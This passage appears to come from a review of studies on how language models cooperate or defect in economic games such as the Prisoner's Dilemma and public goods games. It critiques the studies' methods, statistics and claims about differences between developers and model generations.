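| Grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular network | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
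| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, and cooperation in both groups fell early and then stabilised. But the individual models were far more alike than the people, except in the irregular network with fixed neighbours.

Identical players who each cooperate 30% of the time average the same cooperation rate as a group of 30 constant cooperators and 70 constant defectors, but the identical players' rates differ only by chance. Over 50 rounds (a number chosen for illustration), chance would give them a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Llama 4's standard deviation on the grid is 6.9 points, so chance could explain most of the differences between its copies there.

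Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison using simulated players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate. In the irregular network with fixed neighbours, these players matched the human distribution better than Llama 4 did, with a Wasserstein distance of 7.4 points against 9.1. With changing neighbours, Llama 4 was closer, at 10.9 against 12.6. Although the random players had no strategy, they had the advantage of starting with the right average.

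The averages can also match when players follow different rules. Suppose one group always cooperates 30% of the time and another cooperates as often as its neighbours did in the last round. If the neighbours cooperated 30% of the time, both groups have the same average. If a researcher adds cooperators and the neighbours' rate rises to 60%, the first group stays at 30% and the second moves to 60%. A simulation with the right average can therefore wrongly predict what happens when conditions change.

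Llama 4 followed a different rule from people. On the grid with fixed neighbours, people who had just defected became more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, while Llama 4 became less likely to. After a cooperative move, its cooperation rates typically differed from the human rates by about 40 percentage points.

Giving the agents different temperatures hardly changed the distribution, which supports Teo's argument that temperature can't substitute for a mixed population. Replacing 20% of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data, including the rates after a cooperative move, but a large gap remained.

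### When even the average doesn't match

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds. The people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but 28.5% of the time when their partners changed.

Most of the models didn't react this way. With changing partners, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated 100% of the time, Gemma 7B 88% and Falcon 7B more than 87%. Qwen's rate was the same with a fixed partner, and Gemma's was only five points higher. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when partners changed. Phi's rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50%. Averaged over both conditions, Phi cooperated about as often as people did (39% and 42%), even though they reacted to changing partners in opposite ways.

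Gao and Raffo apparently ran only one 100-round trial per model and condition, and the shuffled condition did not closely match the human one. They told the model that its partner would change, but had it play against an agent without memory. The prompt also described the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, then instructed it to choose only to maximise its points.

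Cooperation was always labeled B and listed first, and defection was always labeled Y. Qwen answered B in every round, which could be unconditional cooperation or a preference for the first option. Swapping the letters would have helped tell these apart.

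## Twenty-five models in thirty-eight games

Results from separate experiments are hard to compare because the prompts, payoffs and opponents differ along with the models. In April 2026, Affonso reduced this problem by having 25 models from seven developers play the same 38 games, including the beauty contest, the public goods game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models range from GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso concludes that models reason about equally well in competitive games but differ greatly in how much they cooperate, depending mainly on the developer.

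### The prompt and the two designs

Each prompt has the same parts as the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt described earlier. It gives the current round and the total number of rounds, as in "round 1 of 10", so the length of the game is never hidden from the model. Most games last 10 rounds, and the rest last 5, 15 or 20.

The neutral option letters come from six pairs, such as J and F or Q and X, and the program shuffles the order of the options every round. A model that always picks the first option would therefore cooperate about half the time. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, Qwen may have cooperated every time because it always picked the first option. According to the supplement, the letter for cooperation may also change from round to round, which would make the history confusing unless the program relabels it. Many models still responded very differently to cooperation and defection, so they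 could evidently tell which was which.

Sixteen of the models, most of them cheaper, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five games per combination. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination, because they cost 10 to 30 times as much per game. The cooperation games had 13 fixed strategies, including always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, grim trigger and several variants of tit-for-tat.

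The paper reports 54,560 trials for the first design and about 3,300 for the second, almost 6,000 more than its stated total of 51,906. The counts in its list of models, 47,969 and 3,937, add up to the stated total. The 54,560 may be the number planned. The number of trials also varies by model, from 1,529 to 4,532 among the 16 cheaper models, so two models may not have faced the same mix of opponents even within one design.

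### Are the models equally good at reasoning?

Affonso uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to measure how much the models differ. It is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. The same calculation for the 25 published cooperation rates gives about 0.5, so the models vary much more in cooperation than in the other two measures.

However, a coefficient of variation depends on where the scale starts. The coordination scores run from 0.62 to 0.85, but two players choosing at random between two options match half the time. Measured from that level, the best model's score is almost three times the worst model's. Also, one of the six coordination games is matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid it, so a high matching rate there isn't a sign of skill.

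The strategic depth score runs from 0.54 to 0.90. It combines two beauty contests (p = 2/3 and p = 1/2), two centipede games and the 11–20 money request game. In a centipede game, players take turns choosing whether to end the game with a slightly better payoff for themselves or pass, and backward induction predicts that the first player ends it at once. The paper's tables don't list beauty contest guesses separately, so they can't be used to compare the models with Nagel's students.

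There are several problems with the score:

- The score uses the usual logarithmic formula for depth, which gives an infinite depth for a guess of 0. The paper doesn't explain how it handles this or how it combines the five games.
- It averages guesses over the rounds of a game, so a model can score higher just by copying the previous target.
- The description of the beauty contest doesn't give the number of players. If the models played it in pairs, like most of the other games, 0 is a dominant strategy and a low guess requires no prediction.
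- The rules given for the 11–20 game are wrong. They pay both players if their requests add up to 20 or less, but the lowest possible requests add up to 22. The lower request therefore always wins, and the best reply is to undercut the other player down to 11. The paper lists 15 as the equilibrium.

Kim and Alekseenko and colleagues found widely different guesses, which also counts against the idea that models have converged on one depth of reasoning. Models can differ in this way and still get similar scores if the scores don't reflect the difference.

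### Cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5%

The table shows 14 of the 25 models. The third column is the share of rounds, from the second onwards, that followed a cooperative move by the opponent. The last column, the average of the two before it, shows how often the model would cooperate if its opponents cooperated half the time.

| | Cooperation rate | Opponent had just cooperated | After cooperation | After defection | With opponents at 50% |
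|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Played only fixed strategies** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 72% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 71% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 67% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 68% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 66% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 52% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 32% |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 53% | 34.0% | 1.8% | 18% |
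| **Also played other models** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 62% | 83.6% | 0.3% | 42% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 56% | 67.2% | 18.3% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 50% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 37% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 27% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 32% | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 31% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% |

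Affonso describes the range as a 48-fold divergence. The ratio is that large mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates 11 times as often as GPT-5 Mini, the second least cooperative model.

These numbers combine results from ten games (four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games and three others), although the paper's first figure labels them as Prisoner's Dilemma rates. The tables don't separate the games, so a model's rate doesn't show whether the model contributes to a public good as readily as it cooperates with a single partner.

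Cooperation doesn't always mean the same thing in these games either. In the public goods games, four players have up to 10 tokens each and the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3, which makes all three social dilemmas. But according to the supplement, the program multiplies the pot by the MPCR and then splits it equally. Taken literally, this means a token contributed at 0.8 returns only 0.2 to each player, or 0.8 in total, so contributing makes the group poorer. This may only be a mistake in the description.

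In another game, players harvest from a shared resource and keep what they take, unless the total exceeds 70 units, in which case everyone gets nothing. With these payoffs, staying well below the limit only leaves units unused, although the supplement treats it as best for the group. In a third game, players choose whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of them go. Neither going nor staying home corresponds to cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

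### The same strategy against different opponents

How often a reciprocating player cooperates depends on its opponent. The table shows how often three simple strategies cooperate over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and how many points they earn with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100%, 30 points | 100%, 30 points | 10%, 9 points |
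| Tit-for-tat, but defects in round 10 | 90%, 32 points | 90%, 32 points | 10%, 9 points |
| Always defect | 0%, 50 points | 0%, 14 points | 0%, 10 points |

Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, so how often it cooperates depends on whom it plays. Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like this, and its cooperation rate in individual games has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. GPT-5 Nano defects against almost everyone, so its standard deviation is 4 points.

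This makes comparisons between the two designs unreliable. Many of the fixed strategies cooperate with a cooperative player, while the 16 cheaper models also played GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which seldom cooperate with anybody. Affonso takes the gap of about 30 points between Anthropic's frontier models and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a sign that Anthropic's more capable models are more cooperative. But Opus 4.6's opponents had just cooperated in 72% of cases, compared with 50% for Haiku's. The gap would shrink from 32 points to 12 if both had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, and to about 17 if Haiku had faced the same mix as Opus.

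That doesn't mean the choice of opponents explains the whole difference, because players also influence how their opponents behave. Haiku's figures imply that it cooperated in only about two-thirds of opening rounds, whereas Opus always did, so some of the defections Haiku met may have been retaliation. The adjustment is also rough because a model may respond differently to cooperation from a player who has never defected than to cooperation from one who chooses at random, so its rate after cooperation also depends on the opponents.

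If all models faced equally cooperative opponents, GPT-5 Nano would still cooperate least, at 2% of the time, and Opus 4.6 most, at 49%, close to the 50% of a perfect tit-for-tat player. The middle of the ranking changes more. For example, GPT-4.1 has a higher overall cooperation rate than GPT-4o Mini but would have a lower one after this adjustment.

A model's cooperation rate in one experiment is also a poor guide to its behavior in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time in Affonso's games, but 85% of the time in one of the tournaments run by Payne and Alloui-Cros, where the last round was not known in advance and the opponents and games were different. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 71% of the time in Affonso's games, far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the aggressive strategies that the two models wrote for Zúñiga Bolívar took over equally rarely with a balanced start and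 the standard prompt.

A model's beliefs about its opponent may also matter. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices are correlated with theirs as with a copy of themselves. Affonso's prompt describes the opponent only as "another player", which gives a model little reason to expect such a correlation, even when it is playing a copy.

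Human rates have the same problem. Affonso places people near the middle of the models' range because people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, but the models played ten rounds, mostly against programs or other models. The paper also claims that no representative human sample has sustained cooperation as high as the most cooperative models'. But how much people cooperate depends heavily on the rules. Gürerk's students ended up contributing almost everything once they could punish free-riders.

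### Changes between model generations

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative with each generation. The cooperation rate of the Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5), and that of the Nano models fell from 15.1% (GPT-4.1) to 1.5% (GPT-5). All five played in the same design, and the changes are far too large for differences in opponents to explain. GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 10.5% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

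Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate with GPT-5 Nano's. The upgrade to GPT-5 Mini would still make a noticeable difference, since cooperation falls eightfold and defection rises from 50% to 94%, slightly less than double.

The decline doesn't extend to OpenAI's larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. The confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap, so there is no clear change from the oldest model to the newest. But the rate more than doubled from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, which shows that a developer's next model can reverse most of an earlier drop.

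Google's Flash models, by contrast, cooperated more with each generation, rising from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and 56.8% (Gemini 3), and all three again played in the same design. But Google's newest model in the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, cooperated 35.7% of the time, 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, although the abstract describes Google's cooperation as rising. Anthropic's frontier models hardly changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6, with Sonnet going from 69.0% to 70.9% and Opus from 70.4% to 71.5%.

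So a buyer who has tested one version of a model knows little about how cooperative the next one will be. This may be the paper's most useful conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the comparison between designs.

### What models do in the last round

The table gives cooperation rates by round, again pooled over games and opponents.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
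| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 68.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 69.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro's percentages correspond to 33 cooperative moves in 61 ninth rounds and none in 61 tenth rounds, so the model reliably recognises the end of the game. Affonso calls this strategic exploitation and compares it with a theory by the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which selfish players cooperate for most of a finite game to keep up a reputation for reciprocity, then defect near the end.

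Gemini's play fits the theory and is also the best possible reply to tit-for-tat. But a player set on exploiting others would have defected much earlier against opponents that always cooperate. GPT-4.1's cooperation drops almost as sharply in round ten, so the pattern isn't unique to Google's models.

Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as a terminal value, something it pursues for its own sake. Its 57% cooperation rate in the last round doesn't show this on its own, because that figure covers both opponents who had been cooperating and opponents who had been defecting. At its usual rates of cooperation (92.8% after an opponent cooperates and 4.5% after one defects), Opus would reach 57% if 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. That share is plausible, since Opus itself cooperated 56% of the time in that round, so it appears to have played the last round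 like any other.

A player that valued cooperation for its own sake would presumably also cooperate more than 4.5% of the time after a defection. Opus could value reciprocity, or it could copy the other player out of habit and ignore the round number. Affonso acknowledges that these models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation, but they wouldn't need it to defect in the last round.

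The models' written reasons include fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. This is consistent with a preference for fair outcomes, but also with a habit of cooperating that the models justify as they go along. Splitting these final choices by opponent would give better evidence, because a model that cooperates in the last round with a player who always cooperates gives up two points and cannot be rewarded for it later. Comparing games with and without an announced end would show whether the models take the end into account at all.

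Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't fit the description of Anthropic's models as last-round cooperators. Its cooperation rate fell from 61% to 32% in round ten. Overall it is as cooperative as Anthropic's other models, and it was released only months before Sonnet 4.6, so last-round behaviour can change between versions even when average cooperation doesn't.

### Responses to cooperation and defection

Affonso sorts the models into types by how often they cooperate after each kind of move. "Strict reciprocators" such as Claude Opus 4.6 usually return cooperation and seldom forgive a defection, while "grudge-holders" such as Gemini 3 Pro almost never forgive. Affonso compares strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders to grim trigger.

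The forgiveness rate is the same for these two strategies, because neither ever cooperates right after a defection. They differ only once the opponent cooperates again. Payne and Alloui-Cros use a four-way breakdown that captures some of this difference, because it also accounts for the model's own last move.

The difference in forgiveness is also tiny for some models. Opus 4.6 cooperated in about eight of 179 cases after a defection, and Gemini 3 Pro in about five of 181. GPT-4.1, with a forgiveness rate of 1.5%, should be a grudge-holder by the paper's thresholds, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator. The evidence is much better for Gemini 3 Flash, which forgave in 0.3% of 1,875 cases.

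Affonso argues that forgiving 4% to 9% of defections keeps reciprocators from getting stuck in mutual defection, but it would rarely do so in a ten-round game. A player who forgives each defection with a probability of 4.5% has only a 31% chance of forgiving even once in eight rounds.

The models differ more in how often they cooperate after an opponent has cooperated, at 92.8% for Opus and 77.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this gap comes from the last round, in which Gemini always defects. If 60% of its opponents cooperated in round nine, leaving out the last round would raise Gemini's rate to about 86%.

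Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that cooperated more after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). Affonso concludes that opponents could exploit it by defecting. However, these rates pool ten games, and the same pattern could appear if Llama ignored its opponents' moves within each game but happened to cooperate more in the games where they defected more. In the public goods games in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the same model contributed almost all its tokens.

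### How much depends on the developer?

The paper calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, ahead of the model's size, reasoning ability and generation. The table it cites as evidence contains only averages and ranges by developer, and the supplement says that formal tests would have too little statistical power.

A model's developer accounts for about 40% of the variation in the 25 cooperation rates. Much of that could be due to chance, because seven labels assigned at random to 25 models would account for 25% on average, and three of the developers have only one model each. The choice between the two designs accounts for 36%, whereas a random split into two groups would account for about 4%. The frontier models averaged 55% cooperation and the others 30%, so a model's capability and its opponents matter at least as much as its developer, but the experiment can't separate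 the effect of capability from that of opponents.

Cooperation rates also vary widely among models from the same developer. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. Only Anthropic's frontier models are close together. The company's two Haiku entries, one with thinking and one without, have almost the same rate and are in the middle of the overall ranking.

Affonso also compared the words that models used in their explanations. A silhouette score ranges from −1, when a model's text is closer to that of other developers' models, to 1, when it is closer to that of the same developer's other models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, while the score for all developers together was 0.001. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, and GPT-5 Nano used it 0.2 times. The method counts words, so Anthropic's models may be similar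 in how they write rather than in how they make decisions. Two models can use the same vocabulary and still play differently, as Haiku and Opus did.

Affonso attributes the models' shared competence to mathematics and logic in the text that all developers train on, and their differences in cooperation to later training. Anthropic uses constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles, while other developers rely more on human ratings. This is conjecture, and Affonso acknowledges that observational data can't identify the cause. The experiment didn't vary any model's training, and the developers' models also differ in size, data and much else.

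The paper's own results also count against the theory. If constitutional AI instils cooperation as a terminal value, Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 should show it too, but Haiku often opened by defecting and Sonnet 4.5 often defected at the end. Testing the theory would require training copies of the same base model in different ways and having them play the same opponents. Liu and colleagues took this approach with small open models and found that the effect of post-training varied by model family.

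## What each game can and cannot show about a model

Players in a beauty contest have no common gain from cooperating, so a low guess does not show whether a model would cooperate. It is not clear evidence of deep reasoning either, since it may also come from recalling the answer or expecting opponents to reason well.

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma or public goods game, defection is the dominant strategy, so a selfish player doesn't need to predict what others will do. A model that cooperates anyway may be giving weight to other players' payoffs, following an instruction or a habit from training, or misreading the rules. Its cooperation doesn't show that it reasons only a few steps ahead, because reasoning further about the other players wouldn't change which choice earns it more.

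Some games test strategic reasoning and cooperation at the same time. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models in four social dilemmas, includes the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the lower bidder gets $2 more and the higher bidder gets $2 less. If both name $5, each gets $5, but a player who undercuts the other by naming $4 gets $6. Repeating this reasoning leads both players down to $2. A player who names $5 may be trying to cooperate or may not have thought about being undercut. Having the same model play a beauty contest and a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma would help separate the two explanations.

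### A small public goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose you and another player each have one token and can keep it or contribute it to a shared pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally, so the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is 0.75. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

| | The other contributes | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You contribute | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.75, 1.75 |
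| You keep | 1.75, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

Keeping the token earns 1.75 instead of 1.5 if the other player contributes, and 1 instead of 0.75 if they don't. But both players earn more if both contribute than if both keep their tokens, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which contributing is cooperation. With a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of m, the four payoffs are 1 + m, 2m, 1 and m, which are in the order a Prisoner's Dilemma requires whenever m is between 0.5 and 1.

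Not every Prisoner's Dilemma is equivalent to a public goods game of this kind. In this public goods game, keeping the token gains 1 − m, or 0.25, whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so it has no such equivalent. The version that Tewolde and colleagues use has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so defecting always gains 1 point, and the game is equivalent to a two-player public goods game with an MPCR of 2/3. A model may therefore cooperate at different rates in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma just because the payoffs differ.

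### More players and partial contributions

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who retaliates hurts only the partner who defected. In a public goods game with four players and an MPCR of 0.4, withholding 20 tokens to punish one free-rider costs each of the other three players 8 tokens, including the two who contributed. Those two may mistake the retaliation for free-riding and withhold their own tokens. Tit-for-tat also has no single equivalent in a group, because a player could cooperate when everyone else did, when most did, or in proportion to the others' average contribution.

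Blame is also harder to assign. If players see only the average contribution, a group in which one player gives nothing and two give 15 tokens each looks the same as a group in which all three give 10.

Larger groups also change what theory predicts. If n players all use grim trigger, cooperation is stable when the chance of another round is at least

(1 − m) / ((n − 1) × m).

If the pot is always multiplied by 1.5, m falls as the group grows, and the required chance rises from 33% with two players to 56% with four and 63% with ten. A single defection, even an accidental one, then ends cooperation for the whole group.

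In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues tested, a player who cooperates gives up half of what the others gain in total. GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game but cooperated about half the time in the other dilemmas. The extra player may be the reason, although the amounts at stake were also smaller.

Public goods games usually let players contribute part of their tokens, so researchers can observe partial cooperation. In an all-or-nothing game, they could not see when conditional cooperators want to give slightly less than the other players. But partial contributions can be hard to interpret. A model that gives 10 of 20 tokens may have chosen a compromise or just picked the middle of the scale, and a model that chooses at random also averages 10.

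### What the Prisoner's Dilemma does better

The Prisoner's Dilemma is better than the public goods game for studying reciprocity and forgiveness, because the model has only one partner to respond to. A researcher can script a partner that defects once and then always cooperates, and count how many rounds the model takes to cooperate again. Each round also has only four possible outcomes, so it is easy to estimate how often a model cooperates after each one. A public goods round with four players who can each give 0 to 20 tokens has 21⁴ = 194,481 possible outcomes, so researchers have to use averages.

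The main weakness of the Prisoner's Dilemma as a test is that it is so well known. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested did better in it than in the other three dilemmas, and the researchers suspect that this is because the game is simple or appears so often in training data. Neutral option labels hide the words "cooperate" and "defect", but a model can still recognise payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Recognising the game could make a model more or less cooperative, since textbooks recommend defection in the one-shot game and praise tit-for-tat in the repeated one.

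A good control is to make cooperation the dominant strategy, as in the games where Qwen3-32B still defected in some last rounds.

### Why the same model cooperates in one study and defects in another

In the one-shot dilemmas of Tewolde and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time. In Affonso's games, the same two models cooperated 69.0% and 56.8% of the time. The two experiments differ in several ways:

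| | Tewolde and colleagues | Affonso |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | One | Usually ten, with the end announced |
| Goal in the prompt | Maximise your own points | None stated |
| Opponents | Six models, including copies | Fixed strategies; for Gemini 3 Flash, also other models |
| Games averaged | Four social dilemmas | Ten games, not all of them social dilemmas |

Much of the gap comes from the number of rounds. Tewolde and colleagues also had the models play repeated games with an 80% chance of another round, and still told them to maximise their own points. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Claude's average rose from 0.11 in one-shot games to 0.62 in repeated ones. Gemini's rose from 0.13 to 0.65 without reasoning and from 0.09 to 0.63 with it. Both models can therefore defect in one experiment and often cooperate in another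 without any change in their goal.

The number of rounds is probably not the whole explanation for Claude, because it still cooperated in 32% of Affonso's last rounds, which have the same incentives as a one-shot game. Some of that cooperation may come from the games that aren't social dilemmas, and some from the lack of a stated goal. Gemini 3 Flash's cooperation dropped sharply in the last round, so the number of rounds may be the whole explanation for that model.

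The experiment by Huynh and colleagues gives better evidence on the effect of a stated goal, since adding one almost eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's pointless contributions. A prompt that states no goal tests what a model does by default, and adding a goal tests how the model pursues it, so the two contribution rates can differ widely and both be correct.

The same six models can also look very cooperative or mostly uncooperative depending on whom they play. In the repeated games of Tewolde and colleagues, the average payoff was 0.59 when all six models were equally common. It rose to 0.99 in a simulation where higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others. When partners changed every round and players could see their new partner's record, the average was only 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners.

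Two one-shot experiments can also disagree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in all 100 of Li and Shirado's one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, defected in those of Tewolde and colleagues. Both the models and the prompts differed. Li and Shirado's prompts didn't state a goal, left open whether the players would interact again, and always listed cooperation first. Finding out which of these differences matters would take an experiment that changes one at a time.

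### Do results survive a change of wording?

Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested how much models' choices depend on wording. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven one-shot games, varying the story and style but keeping the rules, options and payoffs the same. GPT-4.1 nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models (8B and 70B) played every version with randomly drawn payoffs, either answering directly or reasoning step by step first.

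For each game and model, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the model's choice from the payoffs. They fitted it once to choices made under a set of source wordings and once to choices made under a different, target wording, then compared the two regressions on new choices from the target wording. If wording doesn't matter, both should make the same predictions. The researchers measured the difference as a total variation distance, which is 0 if predictions and choices have the same joint distribution under both regressions and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap.

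The average distance was 0.349, but it varied a lot by game. The last column shows how step-by-step reasoning changed it.

| | Average distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between lotteries | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | about 0.200 | −0.010 |
| Two-player games with two options | about 0.200 | −0.265 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 | +0.093 |
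| Dictator game | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust game | 0.525 | −0.044 |

By this measure, results from a public goods game carry over to new wordings less well than results from a beauty contest. Reasoning reduced the distance by about 80% in the two-player games with two options, a class that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had small distances in the three games it played (0.049 in the lotteries and the two-player games, and 0.129 in the beauty contest), but it didn't play the public goods game.

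The distance doesn't measure how much the choices change. If a new wording moves every predicted contribution from 5 tokens to 6, and the calculation puts 5 and 6 into separate bins, the distance is 1, although the model's behavior has hardly changed. Another result in the paper suggests a smaller effect. Adding wording as a predictor increased the regression's explained variation by 7.6 percentage points without step-by-step reasoning and by 3.4 with it. So wording matters, but a distance of 0.464 doesn't mean that 46% of contributions would change.

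Dong and colleagues argue that a model aligned with its user's goals should respond only to the payoffs, so any dependence on wording is a failure. This seems right if the user cares only about the payoffs and the prompt says so. If the prompt states no goal, however, the story may be the model's only clue to what the user wants. A model could reasonably contribute more to a well shared by neighbours than to a fund shared by rival firms, even if the payoffs are identical.

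The four models that played every game are also small or old by 2026 standards. Every game was one-shot, so the study can't show whether reciprocity and forgiveness carry over to new wordings.

### Predicting people from one game to another

If a game measures a lasting trait, a player's choices in it should help predict their choices in other games. Huang and colleagues tested this with human players by showing models how a person had played other games and asking them to predict that person's first move in a new one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best of the 20 models was off by 24.8 points on average, and Claude Opus 5 by 25.8. If people's choices were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would be off by 25 on average. When models instead saw the person's earlier rounds of the same game, the smallest average error was 17.7.

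This is weak evidence that people are inconsistent, because the models may have missed connections that exist. It also doesn't show how consistent the models are, which researchers could test by using a model's choices in one game to predict its choices in another.

The benchmark gives more direct evidence that knowing economics is different from predicting people. GPT-5.4 answered 95.6% of questions from the International Economics Olympiad correctly but won only 8% of its beauty contests against recorded human play. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, answered 78.4% correctly and won 17% of its contests, which tied for the best result. GPT-5.4 may have guessed too low for human opponents, although win rates alone can't show this.

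Huang and colleagues also found that models understate how much people's answers vary. Across nine prediction tasks, the leading general-purpose models reproduced 53% to 70% of the standard deviation in human answers. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reproduced 93% but was much worse at predicting individuals. A model's fit to the population is therefore a poor guide to how well it would stand in for a particular person.

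### From games to teamwork

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested whether behavior in games predicts how well models work together. In the study, 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters played six games in two groups of five, with 50 simulations per game. The games included a public goods game but not the Prisoner's Dilemma or the beauty contest.

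The same models then worked on a shared budget as teams of agents that analysed data and wrote a scientific report. The researchers ran 17,388 projects, each with four teams of two or three agents. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The quality score depends mainly on whether a report contains features such as specific numbers, statistical tests and references to standard methods.

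The table shows how the scores differ for a model that is one standard deviation higher on a given game measure. The estimates control for the other games, model size, whether the model is a thinking variant, three capability benchmarks and the project's conditions.

| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribution to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
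| Shared resource: amount taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Shared resource with sanctions: amount taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Team production: amount withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative behaviour in games robustly predicts team performance, though they make clear that this is an association, not a causal effect. Their estimates are hard to reconcile with a single cooperative trait, because models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and much less complete but scored higher on quality.

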